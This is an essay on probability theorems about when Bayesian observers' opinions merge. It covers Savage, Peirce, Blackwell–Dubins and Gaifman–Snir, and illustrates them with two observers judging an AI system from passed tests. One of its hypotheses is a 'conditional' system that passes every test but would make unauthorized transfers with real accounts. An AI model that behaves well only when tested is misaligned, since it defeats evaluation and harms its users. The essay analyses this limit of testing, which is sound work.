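# Merging-of-opinions theorems and whether testing can resolve disagreement about AI alignment

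## Two observers and one record of passed tests

Ann and Ben have the same list of test results for an AI system, which has passed every test. Ann thinks the system is probably aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers and users intend in both tested and untested situations. Ben thinks it probably is not. Neither has private information, both reason carefully, and each knows what the other thinks. Would more tests bring their opinions closer together?

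Merging-of-opinions theorems in probability theory answer a general form of this question. They state conditions under which people who start with different probabilities and learn from the same data end up with nearly the same ones. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best known of these theorems in 1962, and Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved another in 1982. Since the proofs are not in doubt, if Ann and Ben keep disagreeing as the record of tests grows, we should look for the reason in the theorems' conditions.

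### Three hypotheses about the system

Ann and Ben agree that there are three possibilities. A *sound* system behaves well on all inputs. A *conditional* system behaves well on every input the testers use but misbehaves on some others. For example, it might handle every task in the test suite properly but make unauthorized transfers when left alone with a company's real accounts. A *faulty* system fails each test with a fixed probability, here 5 percent, independently of the other tests. The numbers are invented for illustration.

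| Hypothesis | Chance of passing one test | Ann's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Faulty | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Only a sound system counts as aligned, so Ann's probability that the system is aligned is 0.72 and Ben's is 0.05. Part of the gap arises because Ben gives the faulty hypothesis a higher probability than Ann does. The rest comes from how they weigh the sound hypothesis against the conditional one. If both were certain that the system would never fail a test, Ann would think it nine times as likely to be sound as conditional, and Ben would think it nine times as likely to be conditional as sound.

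These probabilities measure personal confidence. The American statistician Leonard Savage explained how to read such a number in a 1959 lecture to London statisticians, published with replies from other statisticians in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962). Dividing the probability of an event by the probability that it does not happen gives the odds that the person would barely be willing to offer on it. Ann's 0.72 corresponds to odds of 18 to 7 that the system is sound, and Ben's 0.05 to odds of 1 to 19. Savage had in mind an idealized person who never accepts a combination of bets that is sure to lose. He admitted that real people cannot fix their odds with much precision, and his examples were whether a keg of nails meets an industrial standard and whether thick dust covers the moon. For a real Ann, 0.72 would stand in for a vaguer judgment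 such as "fairly likely".

Savage's theory requires little more than consistency. Ann and Ben each have a consistent set of numbers, so neither is making an error under the theory. Savage (1972) accepted this in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. He wrote that his criteria do not guarantee agreement on every question among honest people who communicate freely, and that some disagreement comes from neither dishonesty nor bad reasoning. Only evidence could bring Ann and Ben closer together.

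### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probabilities that an observer holds before taking in some evidence are the observer's *prior*. The probabilities that the observer holds afterwards are the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them: the posterior probability of a hypothesis equals its prior probability, times the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. That last quantity is a nuisance to compute, but it is the same for every hypothesis. When an observer compares two hypotheses by dividing one posterior by the other, it cancels and leaves a simpler rule:

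posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the result is on one hypothesis divided by how probable it is on the other.

A sound system passes a given test with probability 1 and a faulty one with probability 0.95, so a single pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.95, or about 1.053, in favor of sound over faulty. It raises Ann's odds of sound against faulty from 0.72 / 0.20 = 3.6 to about 3.79, and Ben's from 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1 to about 0.105. Both have multiplied their odds by the same factor, and they remain about as far apart as before.

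One passed test is weak evidence, but the tests are independent given each hypothesis, so their likelihood ratios multiply. After 14 passes in a row, the odds of sound against faulty have roughly doubled for both Ann and Ben. A single failure, by contrast, would leave them both certain that the system is faulty, because a sound system never fails and a conditional one never fails on the testers' inputs. (Real observers would first check whether the test was broken, which the example leaves out.) Ann and Ben's disagreement can therefore last only if the system passes every test.

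Savage also derived the likelihood principle from Bayes' rule, which says that data bear on hypotheses only through the likelihoods. He gave the example of finding 6 red-eyed flies in a sample of 100. In his view, it makes no difference whether the experimenter planned to look at 100 flies or to stop at the sixth with red eyes. Similarly, Ann and Ben need not ask whether the testers fixed the number of tests beforehand or stopped once they felt satisfied, provided that the testers report every result.

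The example also assumes that Ann and Ben agree that a faulty system fails 5 percent of tests and that the other two kinds fail none. Savage thought such agreement was typical of statistical work, where everyone concerned with an experiment often agrees on how probable the data are under each hypothesis, while the prior is "conspicuously personal and vague". He would call these shared probabilities objective only with the caution that they are also opinions, and often rough ones that experienced statisticians adopt to get on with the problem.

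### Why people expected data to end such disputes

The idea that inquiry brings people together is older than the mathematics. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American philosopher Charles Peirce described doubt as an irritation that people struggle to escape, and he called this struggle "inquiry". He held that its sole object is "the settlement of opinion". Peirce argued that people cannot keep clinging to whatever they already believe, because they meet others who think differently, realize that those opinions may be as good as their own, and lose confidence. The problem then becomes how to settle belief in a whole community. Peirce saw that a state could do this by censorship and terror, and he granted that this method had worked better than private stubbornness.

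Peirce's *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) uses the speed of light to illustrate how he expected science to settle disagreement. One investigator measures the speed from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others by laboratory methods. Their first results may differ, but they converge as each investigator improves his method. Peirce generalized this to all research, claiming that people who start with "the most antagonistic views" arrive at the same conclusion, and that truth is the opinion that all who investigate are fated to reach.

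He called this a hope and gave no schedule for it. He allowed that human perversity might postpone the settlement of opinion indefinitely. His example is also a favourable one, because every method on his list would give a different figure if light were slower. Ann and Ben's tests would give the same results for a sound system and a conditional one.

The 1878 essay contains a reason to think that Ann and Ben disagree about something real. Peirce proposed that the whole meaning of an idea lies in the conceivable practical effects of its object. He thought it foolish for Catholics and Protestants to suppose that they disagree about the wine of the sacrament if they expect all the same perceptible effects from it, now and hereafter. Ann and Ben expect different effects, because Ben thinks the system will probably do harm on some input outside the tests and Ann does not. It is less clear that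 they disagree about something real if no such input ever arises. Peirce considered a diamond that forms inside a cushion of cotton and burns up before anything touches it, and concluded that whether it was hard is a question about how to arrange our words, not a question of fact. But people build AI systems to use them, and that use involves inputs outside the tests.

In his 1954 book, Savage considered a person who makes a long series of observations that are independent and identically distributed under each hypothesis. He proved that this person is almost certain to become highly convinced of the true hypothesis, and can know this before seeing the data. The proof takes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which turns a product into a sum. When the terms have a positive expected value, the law of large numbers makes the sum grow without bound, and so the odds in favour of the true hypothesis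 do too.

Ann and Ben's case illustrates how strong the effect can be. Suppose both dismiss the conditional hypothesis, leaving only sound and faulty. Ann then starts with a probability of about 0.78 for sound, and Ben with about 0.09. After 100 passed tests the likelihood ratio is about 169, which raises Ann's probability to 0.998 and Ben's to 0.94. The gap between them shrinks from nearly 0.7 to little more than 0.05, without either having to concede that the other's starting point was reasonable.

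Savage listed two exceptions to his result, which he called "banal". A hypothesis with prior probability zero stays at zero whatever happens, and observations can't distinguish two hypotheses that give them the same probabilities. The second exception is the main problem here. If the conditional hypothesis is included again, 100 passed tests leave Ann's probability of a sound system near 0.90 and Ben's near 0.10.

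Savage used convergence to answer critics who said that science deals in conclusions all reasonable people must accept, and that a theory built on personal opinion could not account for such conclusions. He replied that any two opinions, if neither is extreme in a technical sense, are almost sure to become very close given enough evidence. In the London lecture he went further and attributed whatever objectivity science has to this tendency of diverse opinions to converge. He repeated the claim four years later in an article with the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman. The article gives the "approximate merging of initially divergent opinions" as one reason why people call empirical research objective, a remark that the philosophers Nielsen and Stewart quote in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*.

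Savage claimed only that evidence brings people to similar opinions, not identical ones. He also noted that however large a programme of observation one fixes in advance, there are pairs of opinions, neither of them extreme, that it will not bring close together. The two-hypothesis version of the example shows why. An observer who initially gave the system a one-in-a-million chance of being sound would give it about one in 6,000 after the same 100 passes, while Ann would give it 0.998. More tests would close that gap, but for any fixed number of tests, another observer could start far enough from Ann that the two would still disagree.

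The British statistician R. A. Fisher had gone further. He argued that if large samples make the prior cease to matter, it should be possible to reach valid conclusions from the data alone. Savage thought this was a mistake, because a wide range of opinions remains possible after any finite amount of data. In his view, people learn from data how to change their opinions, but the data do not determine which opinion is justified.

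Still, the looser version of the hope has persisted. Nielsen and Stewart call it the optimistic thesis about learning, which holds that rational people who learn the same evidence resolve their disagreements. They suggest that something like it underlies much of how people argue and mediate, since it is hard to see why anyone would present evidence to an opponent without some such belief. They also argue that the thesis is false, even for ideal reasoners. This is consistent with the merging theorems, which guarantee agreement only under certain conditions. It is an open question how many of these conditions Ann and Ben satisfy.

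For the theorems to apply, neither observer may give probability zero to something the other thinks possible. Both must agree on how probable each hypothesis makes each test result, and any two rival hypotheses must give different probabilities to at least one result, so that the tests can tell them apart. The data must also continue without limit, because the theorems describe only where opinions end up and put no bound on how long that takes.

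## The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Blackwell and Dubins proved their theorem in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962) without assuming that test results are independent or starting from a list of hypotheses. The theorem is easier to follow after a simpler case, in which observers choose among finitely many hypotheses and the results are independent given each one.

### Finitely many hypotheses

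Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 percent of the time or 40 percent of the time, and an observer wants to know which. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses a coin of this kind to show how one observer learns. Each head multiplies the odds of the 60 percent hypothesis by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. In logarithms, a head adds 0.405 and a tail subtracts 0.405, so that

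log posterior odds = log prior odds + the sum of one term per toss

If the 60 percent hypothesis is true, each term averages 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.081. Over 1,000 tosses the sum averages 81, and chance typically shifts it by about 13 either way. The expected sum grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. An observer who starts at a million to one against the truth has log-odds of −13.8, which 1,000 tosses will almost certainly outweigh.

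Statisticians call the average term the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If the true hypothesis gives each possible result x the probability p(x), and a rival hypothesis gives it q(x), the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible results. Liang proves that it is never negative, and that it is zero only when the two hypotheses give every result the same probability. On average, then, the truth never loses ground to a rival. The divergence depends on which hypothesis is true. If a system fails 5 percent of its tests and the rival hypothesis is a 1 percent failure rate, each test adds 0.041 on average to the log-odds of the truth. If the 1 percent rate is the true one, each test adds only 0.025.

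In Ann and Ben's case, if the system is sound, each test adds ln(1 / 0.95), or about 0.051, to the log-odds of sound against faulty and nothing to the log-odds of sound against conditional.

Savage's result that an observer will almost certainly become convinced of the truth rests on sums of this kind. The reasoning extends to any finite number of hypotheses, as long as neither of his two exceptions applies, because the odds in favor of the truth over each alternative then grow without limit. Two observers with different priors start the sum from different values, but they come to agree because both become convinced of the truth.

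Joseph Doob, an American probability theorist, extended this in 1949 to infinitely many hypotheses, provided that no two of them give the data the same distribution. His result allows exceptions on a set of hypotheses to which the observer's prior gives probability zero. Liang warns that these exceptions matter more than they seem to. An observer who starts out certain that some quantity equals 0 will never learn any other value. This doesn't contradict Doob's theorem, because the observer's prior gives all the other values probability zero.

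### What the theorem states

Blackwell and Dubins worked directly with the probabilities that each observer gives to sequences of results. Ann can compute hers by averaging over her three hypotheses. Her probability that the system passes its first test is 0.72 + 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.99, and Ben's is 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.975. Doing the same for every longer record gives each of them a single probability measure, P for Ann and Q for Ben, which consistently assigns probabilities to events in an endless sequence of tests. An event can concern one result ("the system fails the third test") or all of them ("the system never fails" or "it fails fewer than 1 percent of tests in the long run").

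After n results, each observer has updated and holds new probabilities for everything still to come. The theorem concerns the distance between these two sets of probabilities:

> If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then with Q-probability 1, the total variation distance between the two observers' probabilities for the whole future, conditional on the first n results, goes to zero as n grows.

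*Absolute continuity* of Q with respect to P means that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. In other words, Ann has not ruled out anything that Ben thinks possible, though she may think it very unlikely. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summed up the theorem by saying that rational and "not too opinionated" people will agree given enough common data, and absolute continuity is the exact form of that second condition.

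The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two observers give to any one event. It is 0 when they agree about everything and 1 when some event is certain for one and impossible for the other. Before any tests, the distance between Ann and Ben is 0.30. They differ most on the event that the system eventually fails a test, to which Ann gives probability 0.20 and Ben 0.50. After 100 passes, the distance is about 0.004. This is a strong kind of agreement because it limits how much they can differ about any future test results. It does not extend to whether the system is sound, because the test results never settle that.

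*Q-almost surely* means with probability one according to Q. As Vovk (2023) explains in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, if Q is Ben's opinion, then Ben is certain before seeing any data that his forecasts and Ann's will converge. For Ann to be certain of this too, P must also be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, so that neither observer rules out anything the other thinks possible. Ann and Ben meet this stronger condition, called *mutual absolute continuity*, because both give all three hypotheses nonzero probability.

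If continuity holds in only one direction, the two observers can disagree about whether their opinions will merge. An exercise in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a free online lecture for economists, concerns a coin whose chance of heads is unknown. The first observer thinks the chance is equally likely to be anything between 0 and ½, and the second thinks it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The second has ruled out nothing that the first considers possible, so the first is certain that they will merge, but the second thinks there is an even chance that they won't. If the chance of heads is above ½, the second will learn this but the first never will, and the distance between their predictions will rise to 1.

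Q can also be the process that generates the data, rather than someone's opinion. The theorem then implies that an observer whose prior does not rule out anything that could happen will eventually forecast the whole future almost as well as someone who knows the process.

When Q is an opinion, though, the theorem shows only what a Bayesian should expect. Vovk proved a version that doesn't depend on anyone's prior belief in convergence. At each step, two forecasters announce probabilities for the whole future, and a gambler bets play money against each at the odds that forecaster offers. Vovk constructs a betting strategy that never takes the gambler into debt and guarantees that either the forecasts converge in total variation or the gambler's winnings from at least one forecaster grow without limit. Vovk takes unlimited winnings to discredit that forecaster.

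People sometimes confuse the Blackwell–Dubins theorem with the agreement theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Aumann's theorem concerns two people who share a prior but have different private information. It shows that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), then they are equal. Ann and Ben have different priors and the same information, so Aumann's theorem does not apply to them, and they can know each other's probabilities exactly and still disagree.

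### The proof

The proof follows the ratio Z_n, which is the probability that Ben gave to the first n results divided by the probability that Ann gave to them. It starts at 1. If the system passes the first test, Z_1 is 0.975 / 0.99, or about 0.985. If it fails, Z_1 is 0.025 / 0.01 = 2.5. The argument comes from QuantEcon's lecture and is easiest to follow in five steps.

**Ann expects the ratio to stay the same on average.** Her expected value for Z_1 is 0.99 × 0.985 + 0.01 × 2.5, which is 1 up to rounding, the value the ratio already has. To average the ratio, Ann multiplies Q(x) / P(x) by P(x) for each possible result x and adds the products. Her own probabilities cancel and leave the sum of Ben's, which is 1. The same cancellation works after any record of results, so for Ann the ratio is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value.

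The ratio converges because it is a martingale that never falls below zero, and Doob proved that such a martingale converges to a finite limit with probability one. If it kept swinging between 1 and 2 forever, a gambler could repeatedly buy at 1 and sell at 2, making an endless profit from a fair game with only a limited stake at risk. In Ann and Ben's case, the limit, Z_∞, is 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 if the system never fails and 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5 if it ever does.

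Because of absolute continuity, Ann can recover Ben's probability for any event by adding up her own probabilities over the sequences in that event, each weighted by its limit Z_∞. For the event that the system ever fails, this gives 0.20 × 2.5 = 0.50, which is Ben's probability. Absolute continuity also makes Z_n equal to Ann's expectation of Z_∞ given the first n results. Without it, Ann's expectation of Z_n could be 1 at every stage even though she gives probability 1 to Z_n converging to zero.

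**The distance depends on how far the ratio still has to move.** For a complete future sequence, Ben's conditional probability divided by Ann's is Z_∞ / Z_n, because Z_n is the part of the ratio that the first n results have already used up. If this equals 1 for every possible future, the two observers agree on everything. In general, the total variation distance is half of Ann's average of |Z_∞ / Z_n − 1|. The half is there because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Whatever extra probability Ben gives to some futures he must take from others, and the average counts that amount twice. Since the first n results fix Z_n, it can come out of the average:

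d_n = E_P[ |Z_∞ − Z_n| given the first n results ] / (2 Z_n)

Here d_n is the distance after n results and E_P is the average under Ann's probabilities. Before any tests, the numerator is 0.8 × |0.625 − 1| + 0.2 × |2.5 − 1| = 0.6 and the denominator is 2, so the distance is 0.30, the same as in the direct comparison.

The denominator approaches 2 Z_∞, so it goes to zero only on sequences where Z_∞ is zero. Ben's probability for that set of sequences is Ann's average of Z_∞ over it, which is zero. This is why the theorem holds Q-almost surely.

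**The numerator goes to zero.** The convergence of Z_n to Z_∞ is not enough to prove this, because the numerator is an average over every future still open after n results, and a very unlikely future with an enormous Z_∞ could keep that average away from zero. To rule this out, we can pick a cap M and split Z_∞ into U, the part up to M, and V, any excess above it. U is bounded, so no unlikely future can contribute much, and Ann's expected error in estimating U shrinks to zero (Hunt's lemma). Her expected error in estimating V is at most twice her current expectation of V, which converges to the actual V. In the limit, the numerator is therefore at most 2V. This holds for every M, and since Z_∞ is finite, some M is larger than it, which makes V zero. In Ann and Ben's case a cap of 3 is enough, because Z_∞ is never more than 2.5.

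The numerator vanishes while the denominator does not, so d_n goes to zero. It need not fall at every step, as a small example from QuantEcon shows. There are five possible outcomes, to which P gives 0.2 each and Q gives 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The distance at the start is 0.20. A first observation reveals whether the outcome is among the first two or the last three. If it is among the first two, the holder of Q becomes certain of the second outcome while the holder of P still thinks the two equally likely, and the distance jumps to 0.5. Otherwise it drops to about 0.17. On average the distance rises, to 0.23 by Q's probabilities and 0.30 by P's, so both observers can reasonably expect the first observation to push them further apart. A second observation then reveals the outcome and ends the disagreement.

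### A coin and two priors

In QuantEcon's main example, a skeptic and an optimist watch the same coin, each unsure how often it lands heads. Each starts with a *beta distribution*, from a family of priors for an unknown proportion. An observer with a Beta(a, b) prior behaves as if they had already seen a heads and b tails. After n tosses with k heads, the prior becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the observer's probability of heads on the next toss is (a + k) / (a + b + n).

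The skeptic starts with a Beta(1, 8) prior, which gives heads a probability of 1/9 on the first toss. The optimist starts with Beta(8, 1), which gives heads a probability of 8/9. The total variation distance between their priors is 0.99. They differ most over whether the coin will land heads less than half the time in the long run, which the skeptic thinks is almost certain and the optimist thinks is almost impossible. Both priors have positive density at every value between 0 and 1, so they are mutually absolutely continuous.

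QuantEcon simulated 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time, and 64.3 percent came up heads. Afterwards the skeptic's probability of heads on the next toss was about 0.635 and the optimist's about 0.647. The gap between these forecasts after n tosses is exactly 7 / (n + 9), however the coin lands, so it had fallen from 0.78 to 0.01. The total variation distance had fallen only to 0.23.

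The difference arises because an endless run of tosses would reveal the coin's exact chance of heads. A bet on the whole future can therefore be a bet on that exact number, while a bet on the next toss depends only on each observer's average estimate of it. After 600 tosses, each observer's uncertainty about the number is roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the centers of the two curves are about 0.01 apart. That gap hardly matters for the next toss, but it matters more for whether the long-run share of heads will be below 64.1 percent. The skeptic gives that outcome a probability of about 0.62, and the optimist gives it about 0.38.

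The curves overlap more with further tosses, because the gap between their centers shrinks in proportion to 1/n while their widths shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. The distance over the whole future therefore shrinks, but slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

Strictly speaking, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover this simulation, as QuantEcon points out. Both observers spread their probability smoothly over the possible values, so both give probability zero to the long-run share being exactly 0.65. The theorem allows merging to fail on sets of sequences that Q gives probability zero, and every sequence this coin is likely to produce lies in such a set. The two observers still merge because of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the influence of any smooth prior fades as data accumulate.

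So that the theorem would apply, QuantEcon also ran 80 simulations in which it drew the coin's chance of heads at random from the skeptic's prior. In every run the distance was smaller after 2,000 tosses than at the start, but it still averaged 0.30. It shrank most slowly when the coin landed heads less than 0.4 percent of the time, a range to which the optimist had given almost no probability.

The fixed coin also shows that two observers can merge with each other without either merging with the truth. Someone who knew that the chance of heads was 0.65 would be certain that the long-run share of heads would be exactly 0.65. The skeptic and the optimist still give that event probability zero however many tosses they see, so each remains at distance 1 from the person who knows. All three do, however, come to agree on any single upcoming toss.

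### Strong and weak merging

The economists Kalai and Lehrer named the two kinds of agreement in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (1992, published in a journal in 1994). *Strong merging*, which Blackwell and Dubins proved, means that the observers' probabilities for the whole future come together. *Weak merging* requires this only for the next result, or for any fixed number of upcoming results. Kalai and Lehrer were studying how players in endless games and participants in changing economies settle into equilibrium.

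Strong merging implies weak merging, but the reverse is false. In another QuantEcon exercise, two observers predict a series of measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first is certain that every mean is 0, and the second is certain that the mean of the mth measurement is 2/√m, which approaches 0. After 100 measurements, their forecasts of the next one differ by only about 0.08 in total variation, and the difference keeps shrinking. But the distance between their forecasts of the whole future stays at 1, because the small differences add up and would eventually show beyond doubt which observer was right. If the second observer's mean is 2/m instead, the differences shrink fast enough for the observers to merge strongly, and after 100 measurements the distance over the whole future is about 0.08.

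Weak merging is also possible in some cases where strong merging is not. Laplace's rule gives the next toss of a coin a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2) of landing heads after k heads in n tosses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this rule merges weakly with every coin, whatever its chance of heads, while no single prior merges strongly with all of them. To merge strongly with a coin, a prior must give the coin's exact chance of heads a probability above zero, and it can do this for only countably many of the uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1.

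Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996) introduces an even looser standard, *almost weak merging*. It allows the observers' forecasts of the near future to keep differing at some times forever, as long as the share of times when they differ shrinks to zero.

There are also limits on how long forecasts of the next result can go on differing. Suppose an observer's prior gives the true hypothesis a weight w. The probability the observer gives to any record of results is then at least w times its true probability, so the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the true forecast of each next result and the observer's forecast add up, on average, to no more than ln(1/w), however long the record becomes. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, use an inequality under which the square of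 the total variation distance between two forecasts is at most half their divergence. If the observer gave the truth a prior probability of 1 percent, the squared distances add up, on average, to at most about 2.3. The observer's forecast of the next result can therefore be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 230 occasions, on average, in an unlimited series.

Vovk knows of no comparable limit for forecasts of the whole future. The results he surveys for that case, including his own, show only that the distance eventually goes to zero. Ann and Ben's forecasts of the next test have been close from the beginning, at 0.99 and 0.975. Their dispute about the test record is over whether the system will ever fail, which is a question about the whole future.

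## The Gaifman–Snir theorem

Under the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, Ann's and Ben's forecasts of further test results converge, but the theorem does not cover their main dispute, which is whether the system behaves well on every input, including those nobody tests. A theorem about that claim has to let observers assign probabilities to statements that go beyond the test record, and it needs a condition that connects those statements to the tests. *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) provides a framework with both. When its conditions hold, the observers' probabilities approach 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, which is a stronger result than agreement.

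### Sentences and worlds

Gaifman and Snir start from a formal language for arithmetic. It has a name for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, symbols for addition and multiplication, and logical words such as "not", "and", "for all" and "there exists". To this they add a few *empirical predicates*, which can hold of different numbers depending on how things turn out. One of theirs is P(v), which they read as "the vth toss yields heads". An input to an AI system is a finite string of symbols, so we can put all possible inputs into one numbered list and let G(v) mean "the system behaves well on input v". (If the system can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, the list can have a separate entry for each occasion.)

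A *world* specifies which numbers satisfy each empirical predicate. If G is the only predicate, a world amounts to an infinite list that labels the response to each input good or bad. Arithmetic is the same in every world, but G(13) is true in some worlds and false in others.

G(13) is an *atomic empirical sentence*, which applies a predicate to particular numbers. Testers can check it by trying input 13. With the logical words we can also build sentences that no single test could check. "The system behaves well on every input" becomes ∀v G(v), where ∀v means "for all v". Other sentences express that the system misbehaves on only finitely many inputs, or that its failure rate approaches 5 percent in the long run. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who began the project of giving probabilities to the sentences of formal languages, worked without "for all" and "there exists", so he had no sentence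 for a claim about every input.

An observer in this framework gives a probability to every sentence. Sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds get the same probability, and a sentence that is true in every world gets probability 1. When two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. One more rule covers "for all":

P(∀v G(v)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(G(0) and G(1) and … and G(n))

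If Ann's probability that the system handles the first n inputs falls toward 0.72 as n grows, she must give probability 0.72 to the claim that it handles every input.

Gaifman and Snir prove that an observer's probabilities for finite lists of results determine the probabilities of all other sentences. Two observers who disagree about ∀v G(v) must therefore also disagree about the results on some finite list of inputs. For example, if a list is long enough and includes inputs from outside the test suite, Ann will be far more confident than Ben that the system would handle everything on it.

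### What the theorem states

A sentence *separates* two worlds if it is true in one and false in the other. A collection of tests is *separating* if any two different worlds differ on at least one test in it. The tests G(0), G(1), G(2) and so on are together separating, because two worlds that agree on every input are the same world. The even-numbered tests alone are not, because two worlds can differ only on input 7.

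Theorem 2.1 of the paper has two parts:

> Suppose observers learn whether each sentence in a separating sequence is true, one sentence at a time. Then in almost every world, (I) an observer's probability for any given sentence tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false, and (II) if two observers' priors are mutually absolutely continuous, the largest difference between their probabilities, over all sentences of the language, tends to 0.

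"Almost every world" means every world in some set to which the observer's prior gives probability 1. Gaifman and Snir call two mutually absolutely continuous priors "compatible" and describe them as equally dogmatic. They prove that two priors definable by formulas of arithmetic are compatible exactly when they give probability zero to the same sentences. The usual priors in statistics are definable in this way.

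Part (II) is needed because part (I) guarantees only that the gap between the observers closes on each sentence taken separately. The gap may close at different speeds for different sentences, and the sentence on which the observers differ most can change after every test. Gaifman and Snir illustrate this with the sentence "the next toss yields heads", which refers to a different toss at each stage. If heads and tails keep alternating, a reasonable observer's probability for it will swing between nearly 1 and nearly 0 without settling. Part (II) still applies, so the two observers' probabilities come to match.

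The proof of part (I) uses the fact that an observer's probability for a sentence is a martingale. Since it never falls below zero, it must converge. The limit is the sentence's truth value, because a complete record of separating tests identifies a single world and so settles every sentence. Blackwell and Dubins did not need separation, because they considered only events that the full record would settle.

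Gaifman and Snir proved part (II) by following the ratio of the two priors, much as in the proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. They wrote that, to their knowledge, the result had not appeared before. The philosopher Simon Huttegger describes their work as an independent proof of an analogous result in a different framework. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), he adds that Gaifman and Snir's theorem combines merging with convergence to the truth.

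### The universal claim in two lines

For the claim that every input passes, anyone can check part (I) with a short calculation. Suppose that testers try the inputs in order and the first n pass. If every input passes, then the first n do, so "every input passes and the first n pass" is the same claim as "every input passes". By the definition of conditional probability,

P(all pass | first n pass) = P(all pass) / P(first n pass)

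As n grows, the denominator falls toward P(all pass), by the rule for "for all". The ratio therefore tends to 1 if P(all pass) is above zero.

The numerator is constant, so the ratio changes only through the denominator. Each passed test rules out some of the worlds in which the system fails, and the total probability of those that remain tends to zero. If the prior probability of the universal claim is zero, the ratio stays at zero. The next section covers this case.

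The calculation also requires the tests to run through every input. If they skip some, the denominator falls only as far as the probability that all the *tested* inputs pass, and the ratio tends to

P(all pass) / P(all tested inputs pass)

The ratio is less than 1 unless the observer was already certain that the untested inputs would pass if the tested ones did. It is 0.72 / 0.80 for Ann and 0.05 / 0.50 for Ben, so passed tests leave their probabilities near 0.90 and 0.10.

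In an invented example, two observers see the system pass one input after another, with no input skipped. The first gives the universal claim a probability of 0.01 and the second gives it 0.5. Each distributes the remaining probability by Laplace's rule, which gives n passes in a row a probability of 1 / (n + 1).

| Passes in a row | First observer | Second observer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
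| 9 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 999 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.09 |
| 9,999 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |

The gap widens before it closes, and after 99 passes it is back to its original size. Gaifman and Snir say that nobody can estimate how long the long run is without further assumptions.

A failed test works much faster. If input 40 fails, both observers' probabilities for the universal claim drop to zero at once. The claim is therefore unusually easy to learn about. As long as an observer gives it some probability and rules out no finite record in advance, the observer's probability for it converges to the truth in every world, not just in almost every world.

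### Choosing tests as the results come in

Testers rarely work through a fixed list. They follow up on suspicious answers and drop lines of inquiry that seem exhausted. Gaifman and Snir define a *testing procedure* as a rule that takes a description of the evidence so far and picks the next sentence to check. In their example of an opinion poll, pollsters go down a numbered list of people, toss a coin for each, and ask whether that person approves of the president's policy only if the coin yields a "yes". In the formal version, the procedure checks the tosses as empirical facts, and the observer's prior includes the assumption that the coin is random.

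Theorem 2.2 extends both parts of Theorem 2.1 to any testing procedure that separates almost all worlds. A procedure separates two worlds if its records in them would differ at some stage. The proof turns the procedure back into a fixed list of sentences, the tenth of which is "the tenth check that this procedure makes comes out positive". That sentence may be very complicated, because which check comes tenth depends on the first nine results, but it is either true or false in each world. Gaifman and Snir compare this to game theory, where a game of many moves reduces to one in which each player chooses a complete strategy at the start. The guarantee therefore still holds when testers choose each check based on earlier results, provided their procedure separates almost all worlds.

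Many useful procedures don't separate all worlds. The pollsters never ask people whose coin came up "no", so they can't distinguish two worlds that differ only in what one of those people thinks. But they wanted to know what share of the population approves, and their sample is enough for that.

Theorem 2.4 covers such cases. It applies to any class of sentences for which the procedure produces different records in two worlds whenever a sentence in the class is true in one and false in the other, except perhaps among worlds that together have probability zero. Both parts of the theorem then hold for that class, so the observers converge to the truth about those sentences and to each other. In the poll, they come to agree on the long-run share of people who approve, though perhaps not on whether person 17 does.

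The same theorem covers a less thorough way of testing an AI system. Suppose testers try inputs in order until the system fails on one, then repeat that input forever. They never learn how the system handles the later inputs. But their record in any world where the system fails somewhere differs from their record in the world where it never fails, so the procedure still settles the universal claim.

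No procedure can do better than this. If a procedure would produce the same record in two worlds, an observer who follows it will hold the same probabilities in both at every stage. Those probabilities cannot approach 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so they must fail to converge to the truth in at least one of them. Savage's second "banal" exception, in which two hypotheses give the observations the same probabilities, has the same consequence.

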